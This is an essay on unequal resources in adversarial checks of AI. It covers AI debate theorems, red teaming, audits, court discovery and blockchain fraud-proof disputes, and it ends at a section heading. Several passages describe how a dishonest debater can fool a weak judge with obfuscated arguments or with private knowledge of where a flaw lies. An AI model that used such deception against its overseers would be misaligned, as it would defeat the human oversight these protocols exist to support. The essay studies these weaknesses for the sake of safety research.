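# Unequal Resources Between Producer and Challenger in Adversarial Checks of AI

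## The two sides of an adversarial check and what can be unequal between them

An adversarial check is any procedure that relies on an opponent to bring out the errors in a claim. A criminal trial is one example, and a company paying outsiders to break into its network is another. The idea appeals to people who work on artificial intelligence because those who must decide whether to trust an AI system, or one of its answers, often cannot evaluate it on their own. A regulator cannot tell whether a model is safe by inspecting its billions of numerical parameters, and a person with a hard question may be unable to recognise the right answer. If an opponent has a reason to look for faults, the person deciding only has to assess the faults that the opponent reports.

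An adversarial check has three roles. The *producer* made or controls the system or output being checked. The *challenger* tries to show that the output, or some claim about the system, is wrong. The *judge* decides between them, and may be a person, a weaker AI model, a court or the public. The judge can learn something from a challenger's report of no serious fault only if the challenger was in a position to find one. With AI systems this is often doubtful, because the producer tends to hold the model, the data, the computing power and the records, and sometimes decides what the challenger may publish.

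### Four settings

The tidiest version is AI debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems whose work humans cannot evaluate directly. Two AI agents each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each agent is the producer of its own answer and the challenger of its opponent's. (In a variant that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines, one model proposes and the other only criticises, so the roles separate.)

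Debate rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues state that this requires debaters of roughly equal strength. If one debater, Alice, is much stronger than the other, Bob, she may be able to "lie in ways that Bob cannot refute". They propose having the same model play both sides. This makes the sides equal in ability, at least, but it can't be done with a company and its auditor.

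Red teaming is a looser kind of check, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines as an organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, often carried out with its developers. The red team is the challenger and the developer is the producer, but the developer is often also the judge, since its staff decide whether a finding leads to a fix, a delay or nothing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of industry practice and research, found that exercises called red teaming differ in their purpose (often vague), their resources and the decisions they lead to.

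An audit is a structured evaluation of how well a model, or the methods behind it, meets particular requirements. This is close to the definition in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). When the auditor comes from outside the company, the judge is whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator, a customer or the public. The audit is adversarial in the sense that its value lies in the auditor's readiness to report that the company's claim is wrong, though an outside auditor need not be hostile.

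In court, the challenger might be a rejected job applicant who blames a screening algorithm, or a criminal defendant who disputes the software behind the prosecution's evidence. The party that brings a claim usually has the burden of proof, which means it loses if it cannot establish the facts it relies on. To help it do so, courts provide discovery, the stage of a case in which each side can make the other hand over evidence. Proportionality limits discovery to evidence whose value to the case justifies the cost of producing it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how these rules work when the evidence is inside a company's AI system.

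### Finding, proving and getting heard

The challenger has three separate tasks. It has to find a flaw, meaning the input, the step in an argument or the document where the producer's claim fails. It has to prove the flaw to a judge who may know far less than either side. And it has to get the finding heard by people who can still act on it.

A challenger can succeed at one of these and fail at another. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helped the judge only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to verify. A critic that spots a bug achieves little if the judge just summarises what it wrote. Irving and colleagues give a starker example of a failure of proof. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin, even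 if both know the answer.

Cen and colleagues make a similar distinction in litigation between obtaining information and turning it into evidence that a court accepts as reliable. They also describe a circular problem in discovery. A claimant often has to persuade the judge that material matters before getting access to it, but may be unable to do so without the material.

In AI debate, the judge reads the whole transcript, so the challenger needs no extra resources to be heard. Independent testers of commercial models have no guarantee of being heard. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) says that strict terms of service and the threat of legal action deter public-interest research. It asks companies to give good-faith testers some legal protection and to promise not to close their accounts. Closing a tester's account also stops the search for flaws, which is the challenger's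 first task.

### What can be unequal

Cen and colleagues identify seven sources of asymmetry from court cases over AI and older automated tools: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, compute and infrastructure. Outside court, time and control over publication also matter a great deal. The table describes each one and shows where it hurts the challenger most.

| Source of inequality | What the producer typically holds | Tasks it affects |
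|---|---|---|
| Models | The model itself, its internal workings, unlimited queries, old versions | Finding; proving, when the judge wants to see the failure again |
| Data | Training data, human feedback, benchmark data | Finding; proving, for example that a text was in the training set |
| Documentation | Design decisions and internal test results | Finding, because it shows where to look; proving what the company chose |
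| Logs | Records of what the system did in real use | Finding; proving how often a failure occurs and whom it harms |
| Expertise | The staff who built the system | Finding; proving, including rebuttal of technical claims |
| Compute | Processing power for large-scale tests or retraining | Finding; proving, when proof means reproducing a result |
| Infrastructure | Tools to run, search and grade tests at scale | Mainly finding |
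| Time | Continuous access before release | Finding; getting heard before the release decision |
| Control over publication | A right to approve, redact or withhold | Getting heard; proving, if redaction removes the evidence |

Arguments about access usually concern the model and, increasingly, its data. Cen and colleagues think expertise, compute and infrastructure deserve more attention, and testers' everyday experience supports this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists "crushingly low rate limits", software faults that appear only after a test has run for hours, and providers that substitute a weaker version of the model without notice when their servers are overloaded. An update during an evaluation can invalidate the results already collected. Testers in that position nominally have access to the model but cannot be sure which model produced a failure, so failures are harder to prove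 as well as to find.

Time limits the use of all the other resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate dimension of access, alongside access to the model and information about the model. Evaluators who have enough time can design tests for the particular system, fix the ones that do not work and run them again. When time is short, they mostly run tests they already have, and a dangerous ability that those tests do not reveal goes unreported.

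Control over publication differs from the other items in the table because a company can still block or cut the findings of a challenger who has all the others. The terms vary widely. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic, the company under review, could veto their report or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. Under the terms of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Such disclosure lets readers know whether a report has been redacted. In an earlier exercise, METR's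 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies had no power to approve the final text, but any of them could withdraw partway through without public disclosure.

### How many tests does it take?

A small calculation shows how much resources matter to the search. Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000, and the challenger tests it on inputs drawn at random from the same mix that real users send. Write *p* for the failure rate and *k* for the number of tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

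1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 1,000 tests, this comes to about 9.5%, so the challenger finds nothing wrong about nine times out of ten. With 30,000 tests, it comes to about 95%. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* tests, so finding a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about a hundred failures in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

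So far the challenger's problem is one of budget, and 29,000 more tests would mostly solve it. The challenger needs far more tests when the failures cluster in a part of the system's use that it does not know about. Suppose all the failures occur in long sessions in which the model operates accounting software. These sessions make up 1% of use, and the system fails in one of every hundred of them, so the overall rate is still one in 10,000. A producer whose logs reveal the pattern can run 300 tests on such sessions and have a 95% chance of catching the fault. If the challenger's test inputs include these sessions only a tenth as often as real use does, the failure rate it faces is effectively one in 100,000. A thousand tests then give it a 1% chance of finding a failure, 30,000 give about 26%, and reaching 95% takes some 300,000, a thousand times as many as the producer needs. If the test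 set contains no such sessions, the challenger cannot find the fault by running more tests from it or repeating the same prompts.

Real logs do give the producer an advantage of this kind, though an imperfect one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, kept the earlier part of each, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. They compared this method with a set of deliberately difficult prompts on the kinds of misbehaviour where a comparison was possible. When the frequency of one of these later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. The method also made at least one large error. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its search tool as a calculator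 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Outsiders cannot normally see such conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same procedure with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, and checked the results against OpenAI's private data. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is close enough to be useful. But the errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agentic work, where the model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations and contains little of that work. This is an example of the clustering problem, since a challenger with only public data can predict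 behavior reasonably well in ordinary chat but poorly in newer kinds of use.

Better statistics can help a challenger who can run only a few test queries. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolate from the queries with the highest estimates. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, so it doesn't help with kinds of queries the challenger failed to test. Most of their experiments also used the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, which a challenger sees only if the producer makes them available.

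### Black-box and white-box access

With *black-box access*, a challenger can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With *white-box access*, it can also inspect or alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input). *Grey-box access* lies between the two and covers partial views such as output probabilities. Casper and colleagues add *outside-the-box access*, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results. The other kinds of access don't automatically include this one, since someone who has all of a model's weights may still know nothing about how its developers trained it.

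A tester's access to the model determines which searches are possible. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, while a white-box tester can search for them using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. A white-box tester can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further, to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. If a system declines a harmful request, a black-box tester may be unable to tell whether the model or a separate filter stopped it. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

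Black-box access still has merits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. It probably also makes the challenger's second task easier, since a lay judge can understand an input and a bad output more readily than a pattern of activations. The same paper observes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which explains much of the producers' reluctance. One compromise is to let the auditor run white-box tests through an interface that does not allow copying the weights. Another is to substitute one kind of access for another, which Cen and colleagues argue is often possible.

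A bigger budget would solve the problem for the challenger who ran 1,000 tests, but not for the one whose test set left out the accounting sessions. We therefore need to use the evidence from theory, experiments, company evaluations and courts to determine which of these inequalities make an adversarial check fail, which it can tolerate, and which can be fixed.

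## Proofs about AI debate and the strength they require of the honest side

Most of the theory of AI debate comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. Theorists replace the judge and the debaters with algorithms, set how many computing steps each may take, and ask which questions the judge can answer correctly. A *polynomial-time* algorithm takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Theorists use this as a rough stand-in for what real computers can do. An *unbounded* algorithm has no limit on its number of steps. The resulting theorems specify how much computing power the honest side needs and how much the dishonest side may have.

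### Two unbounded debaters

Irving and colleagues gave the judge polynomial time and both debaters unlimited computing power. On its own, such a judge can answer only questions it can solve in polynomial time. If an agent can show it evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class known as NP. A second agent who can reply extends the range to questions of the form "can Alice say something such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with her?" Each further exchange adds another layer to the question. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. They write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running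 a simulation for exponentially many steps.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a 300-digit number. The judge can test a single number for primality but cannot count them all. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again points to the part that is wrong, and after about 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests that number for primality, having otherwise done only some addition and subtraction.

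In every round, however, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. If he has unlimited computing power, he can count the primes himself, so a lying Alice always loses and lying is harder than refuting a lie. With limited computing power, he may be certain that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half to attack. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy, and they treat whether lying is harder than refuting a lie for real debaters as an empirical question.

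### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020) encountered this difficulty in *Debate update* when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite, but there is no known efficient way to find the primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, picks a threshold X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false, but would have to be able to factor the number to know reliably which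 one to attack. If the dishonest debater divides the range further, the same problem recurs at every level.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They worried more that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and could find no obvious feature that distinguished these from honest arguments.

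They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, but one of them must be false. If A is true, it is the conditional, and otherwise it is "A" itself, so someone unsure about A can't tell which. The liar then defends each statement with two more, built in a similar way, and after ten rounds has 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false.

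Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed, and Bob, the honest debater, doesn't know which. If he attacks one step at random, he has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge can check 100 different steps, the chance rises to 10%, but a 95% chance takes 950 checks, which saves the judge almost no work. Bob can explain that each step is 99.9% likely to be right but the whole argument is still wrong. However, a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual step to side with the honest debater, which they considered probably unreasonable.

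The problem is much milder when a few errors can't change the conclusion. If Alice has to falsify 50 of the 1,000 steps to reach a wrong answer, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of catching her.

The two debaters in these examples have the same computing power. Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw is, and Alice doesn't need to. So equal strength, which Irving and colleagues asked for, is not enough once both sides have limits. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with polynomial-time debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for a polynomial-time judge with access to random numbers to check. They consider this a serious loss, because experts are often justifiably confident of things they could not, in a reasonable time, support with a written argument that a layperson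 could check at every step.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make the producer write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a task that takes T steps, some of which require human judgement, such as deciding whether a scientific study has a clear methodological flaw. It models human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The debaters predict the oracle's answers. Only the judge consults it, and the aim is for the judge to do so only a few times.

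In the basic version, Alice writes out all T steps. Bob either accepts them or names one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The rules also allow cross-examination, in which a debater or the judge can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other.

An honest Bob wins by going through the record and repeating each step. For a task of length T, his work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the task itself, and the number of real human judgements stays constant. Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice, his opponent, because she must write down each step in a form that Bob can check. If one of her 1,000 steps is false, he will reach it. In a related idea, refereed delegation of computation, a client relies on competing servers that it does not trust.

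For our purposes this is the most encouraging of the theorems, since a challenger with modest resources can defeat a producer with enormous ones. (The guarantee also works the other way round, with an honest Alice and an unbounded dishonest Bob.) But it depends on some demanding conditions:

- The full record has to exist in steps that a human could judge. A debater who submits a large piece of software, for example, would have to document how and why every part of it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful AI system may do computations for which no human-checkable record of manageable length exists.
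- The debaters must predict human judgement very accurately. The authors say that this may credit AI systems with too much ability, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would do.
- If human judgements are noisy, the result must not depend too delicately on them. Let K be a number such that shifting the probability of every judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², and the saving disappears once K approaches the square root of T.

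The noisy version also changes what counts as an error. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the literature on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because she estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. She can therefore lose by being overconfident about a study that does have problems.

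### Prover-estimator debate

Complete records are often too long to be practical, so the next protocol again splits claims into parts and examines only a few of them. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) outlines the protocol, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the theory. This July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from the definition of the stability condition explained below.

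Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a small number *q* of subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He might say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false but that he has no idea which.
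4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new probabilities imply. If the two differ in the direction that Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has got wrong. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
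6. After *d* rounds of this, the human judge rules on the claim that remains, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from the ruling and whether she named the right direction.

In earlier protocols, Bob chose which subclaim to attack, so he lost if he couldn't find the flaw. In this protocol, Alice chooses the subclaim and has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, so Bob only needs to be reasonable about his own uncertainty.

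To see why this removes the advantage of obfuscation, suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and the judge immediately rules on whether the subclaim is true. Nine times out of ten it is true and Alice gains 0.1 points. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said that 90% was too high. If Bob had been required to name the false subclaim, Alice would have avoided refutation nine times out of ten.

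#### Stability

The scheme also has a weakness when Alice is telling the truth. A dishonest Bob could slightly lower the probability of every subclaim and so justify a low probability for the main claim, while being only slightly wrong about each part. The *stability* condition limits this. A breakdown of a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim they support is wrong with probability at most ρε.

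Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the literature. If they choose that quarter at random, each favourable study is discredited with probability 1/4 and the claim is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4. For a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a single random error hits each subclaim with probability 1/10 but always overturns the claim. A proof with many indispensable steps is about as unstable as an argument can be, and much less stable than a conclusion that rests on many independent pieces of evidence. A follow-up paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), studies the same condition under the name of fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of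 how easily changes to a yes-or-no function's inputs can flip its output.

#### Completeness and soundness

The main theorem has two halves. The *completeness* half guarantees an honest Alice an average score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), even against a Bob with unlimited computing power, provided she knows the answer to every subclaim and her breakdown is ρ-stable. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ in each round. If Bob lies for several rounds, eventually either he switches to the truth and contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him, and Alice then gains more than she has lost in all the earlier rounds.

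*Soundness* protects an honest Bob. For any strategy that Alice adopts, there is a Bob who keeps her average score at or below

P/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where P is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly and η is a margin of error fixed in advance. This half doesn't require stability. An Alice who lies often therefore scores less than an honest one, provided that η is small compared with 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Both P and the score are averages over many questions, so the theorem supports the use of debate to train models and does not promise the right verdict in any particular debate.

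Stability also determines how quickly a lie would be detected in training. Three rounds of ten subclaims each give 1,000 possible paths, so if Bob picked one at random, he would catch a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. If the breakdown is stable with ρ = 4, a useful signal requires on the order of 4³, or 64, debates.

#### How much computation Bob needs

Bob needs more computation than Alice. The paper describes the extra as modest, and in the sense usual in complexity theory it is. The proof gives a Bob whose size is at most proportional to

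*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question and each component of Bob may include a call to Alice's own strategy. For long questions this grows slowly, as long as *q* stays fixed. In absolute terms the bound can be enormous, since 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Halving η also quadruples it. These are upper limits that make the proof work, and a much smaller Bob may well suffice in practice, but nobody has shown how small he could be.

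The calls to Alice matter more for our question than the exact size. The proof uses Alice to build Bob through repeated corrections. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of true and false subclaims equally likely. It then looks for a test that would let Alice, on average, tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers, because she could exploit any such test. If there is one, the proof adjusts Bob's probabilities to remove it and looks again. A standard theorem about this kind of step-by-step correction (online gradient descent) limits how many adjustments can be necessary. When no such test remains, Alice can't do noticeably better than chance at saying where Bob is wrong. The finished Bob is a compact program that consults Alice at each of these corrections.

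Measuring the openings requires the true answers, which are available only with exponential computing power, so the procedure "cannot be run", in the paper's words. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to find him by training. The paper suggests updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Experiments would have to show whether real models trained this way behave as the theorem predicts.

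In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes, who had helped identify the obfuscated arguments problem, welcomed the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about the problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting both. The 2026 paper concedes that the protocol rejects true claims when Alice can find only unstable arguments for them. It suggests that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest, though that would work only if important questions can be divided this way.

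### What an outside challenger would need

These theorems concern only AI models that argue under rules set by a developer. What follows extends them to auditors and litigants by putting a company or its model in Alice's place and an outside challenger in Bob's. This extension is an inference from the proofs, which do not establish it.

| Protocol | Honest challenger's computing power | Dishonest producer's computing power | What the challenger needs from the producer |
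|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unbounded | Unbounded | Answers in the debate |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial, about T log T | Unbounded | A complete record in checkable steps |
| Prover-estimator debate | A multiple of the producer's | Limited, with the strategy fixed first | The ability to run the producer's strategy many times |

A company that trains two copies of its own model against each other can let Bob consult Alice any number of times. An outsider who can't run the producer's model can't construct Bob as in the proof, even with more computing power. The outsider might still succeed another way, but the soundness theorem doesn't guarantee it.

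Formally, Bob needs only Alice's outputs, not her weights, so generous black-box access might come close to what the proof requires. Bob may need a very large number of calls, which strict rate limits would rule out. He also adapts to one fixed Alice, so if the provider updates or replaces the model during the evaluation, the challenger will have prepared against a different model.

Private knowledge is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power. In the example with ten subclaims, suppose Alice now knows which one is false, while Bob still gives each a 90% chance of being true. She picks the false one and says that 90% is too high, and the judge agrees. She gains 0.9 points by lying about the main question. With the same settings (one round, ρ = 10), an honest answer would have earned her about 0.01 against an honest Bob. The scoring rewards the lie even though the judge has seen the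 false subclaim, because it tests Bob's probabilities against what Alice knows.

A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, in which Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the setting assumes that both have the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same model or similar ones. He wrote that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she will have arguments that Bob can't defend against, so any such result needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". A company's knowledge of its own logs and internal tests would also break that guarantee.

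The theory suggests two ways to repair this. One is to let the challenger look inside the producer's model. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each debater should see the other's activations, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. For an outside auditor, this would mean a form of white-box access. The other is for the producer to supply a complete record of its steps, as in doubly-efficient debate, so that the challenger can be far weaker than the producer and never see its model. Few safety claims about today's most capable AI systems could be set out as a full list of steps that a human could check one at a time, but the result suggests that good documentation can make up for a large disadvantage in computing power.

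### Proofs without a challenger

Debate needs two models with equal abilities, at least one of which is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest that this may be unrealistic, so they remove the challenger and ask when a single untrusted prover can convince a much weaker judge.

Classical single-prover proofs from cryptography can also handle everything in PSPACE. But they assume that the judge has an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, so they fail once the computation consults an oracle such as human judgement or the web. Adding a second debater was originally a way around this. Chen and colleagues do without the second debater, but they need extra assumptions about either the computation or the oracle.

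Their first assumption is that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the simplest version, the prover first sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of all its oracle questions and their answers, so it can't change them later. It then proves that the computation, run with those answers, gives the claimed output. The judge picks some question-answer pairs at random, makes the prover reveal them, and checks them against the real oracle. The number of checks is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't grow with the length of the computation. If ε is 5%, about 60 checks are enough, as in the earlier example of 50 false steps in 1,000.

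This version is secure only against a cheating prover limited to polynomial time, since an unbounded one could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols for robust computations that are secure against unbounded cheaters, but these require more communication and more work from the judge. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes anyway and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse is of little use. Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can make a task more robust.

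The second assumption is that the oracle is a *low-degree polynomial*. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a prover who has used false answers is very likely to fail a check at a single random point. The judge therefore needs only one query to the oracle, even if the computation is fragile. This protocol is also secure only against polynomial-time cheaters. A standard technique can convert any database into a low-degree polynomial, but no one has identified this kind of algebraic structure in human judgement. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

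Both kinds of protocol also require a formal description of the computation, so a claim such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon" would need a great deal of translation into formal terms before a judge could check it this way.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system of this sort can work for all computations that consult an oracle. If a computation makes many queries to a random oracle and its output depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. If an argument depends on each of 1,000 human judgements, a judge alone with the producer would have to check all 1,000. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest challenger who can read the full record and predict those judgements reduces the number to one.

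## Computation disputes in which each side has a budget

The theorems about debate limit how many steps each side can compute, but they assume that a debater can afford to take part in every round. A related branch of theory counts the money and time a dispute takes, because its protocols guard real assets. It began with *refereed delegation*, in which a client with a weak computer gives the same job to two or more powerful ones. If their answers differ, the client acts as judge, or *referee*, and finds out which is wrong while doing almost none of the computation.

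### Halving the dispute

Suppose two parties run the same program for a trillion steps and report different results. The referee asks each for a short cryptographic fingerprint of its machine's state, meaning everything in its memory, at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the parties first diverged in the second half of the run; otherwise, they diverged in the first half. The referee then asks for fingerprints at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Because 2^40 is a little over a trillion, about 40 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, where the parties agree on the state before it but not the state after it. One party supplies the few pieces of memory that the step uses, along with a proof that they match the agreed fingerprint, and the referee carries out the step itself.

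The search resembles the debate about counting primes, except that the honest side needs only enough computing power to run the program, rather than unlimited power. After running it, the honest side knows the correct fingerprint at every midpoint and can tell which half contains the error, which a debater facing an obfuscated argument cannot do.

In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, Nehab and Teixeira (2022) give the work required for a program of *t* steps that uses *s* words of memory, with fingerprints of length *k*. The referee's work is proportional to *k* log *t* + *k* log *s*, and each party's to *t* + *ks* log *t*.

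So far, these disputes are used mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain where computing is expensive because all its computers repeat every computation. Services called optimistic rollups run transactions elsewhere and post only the results. A result stands unless someone disputes it within a challenge period, usually about a week. In the dispute procedure, called a *fraud proof*, a program on the blockchain acts as referee. Each side puts down a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three leading rollups held over $30 billion in February 2025.

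### How a richer opponent can still win

An honest party is sure to win only if it makes every move on time, so a richer opponent can try to exhaust it, for example by posting many false results under many identities. In the original protocol, the honest party has to refute them all, and with *p* competitors its work grows to *p*(*t* + *ks* log *t*). It may run out of computing power if it handles all the disputes at once, but handling a thousand of them one after another, at a week each, would take about 19 years.

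The honest party has to defend the correct answer itself rather than leave the liars to eliminate one another. Otherwise, an attacker can enter the correct result under one of its identities and then lose on purpose by giving wrong fingerprints during the search.

Disputes need deadlines because an attacker could otherwise stall forever, but deadlines also let an attacker win by delaying the honest side's messages. The referee cannot tell whether a silent party is refusing to answer or being blocked. On a blockchain, an attacker can pay the people who assemble the record to leave out the honest side's moves.

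Larger deposits would make false claims more expensive. Nehab and Teixeira object that if the deposit is fixed, an attacker with enough at stake may accept losing many deposits to cause a delay. If the deposit rises with the value in dispute, only wealthy parties can challenge anything.

### Refereed tournaments

Nehab and Teixeira's own answer is to make each party commit at the start to a fingerprint of the computation's whole history, instead of only its result. A party that later gives a false midpoint contradicts its own commitment, and the referee rejects the move. Nobody can then sabotage a correct claim by pretending to defend it, so the claims can meet in a knockout tournament. An honest party facing a thousand false claims has to fight about ten matches. Its total work is proportional to

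*tk* log *s* + (log *p*)(*k* log *t* + *t* + *k* log *s*),

where the number of competitors matters only through its logarithm. The first term is the cost of fingerprinting the state after every step, which would slow the program down enormously. In the practical version, parties take fingerprints millions of steps apart and fill in the gaps only where a dispute arises.

A test of this tournament pitted one honest party against 300 dishonest ones over a calculation of household electricity bills that took about 10 billion instructions. The honest party won in 128 minutes, with all the parties sharing one 48-core machine. Fingerprinting raised the program's running time from 109 to 250 seconds. The test did not include attempts to block messages, to which tournaments are vulnerable. If every round has to allow for a week of interference, a large attack can delay the result for months.

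### "One honest player" as a sum of money

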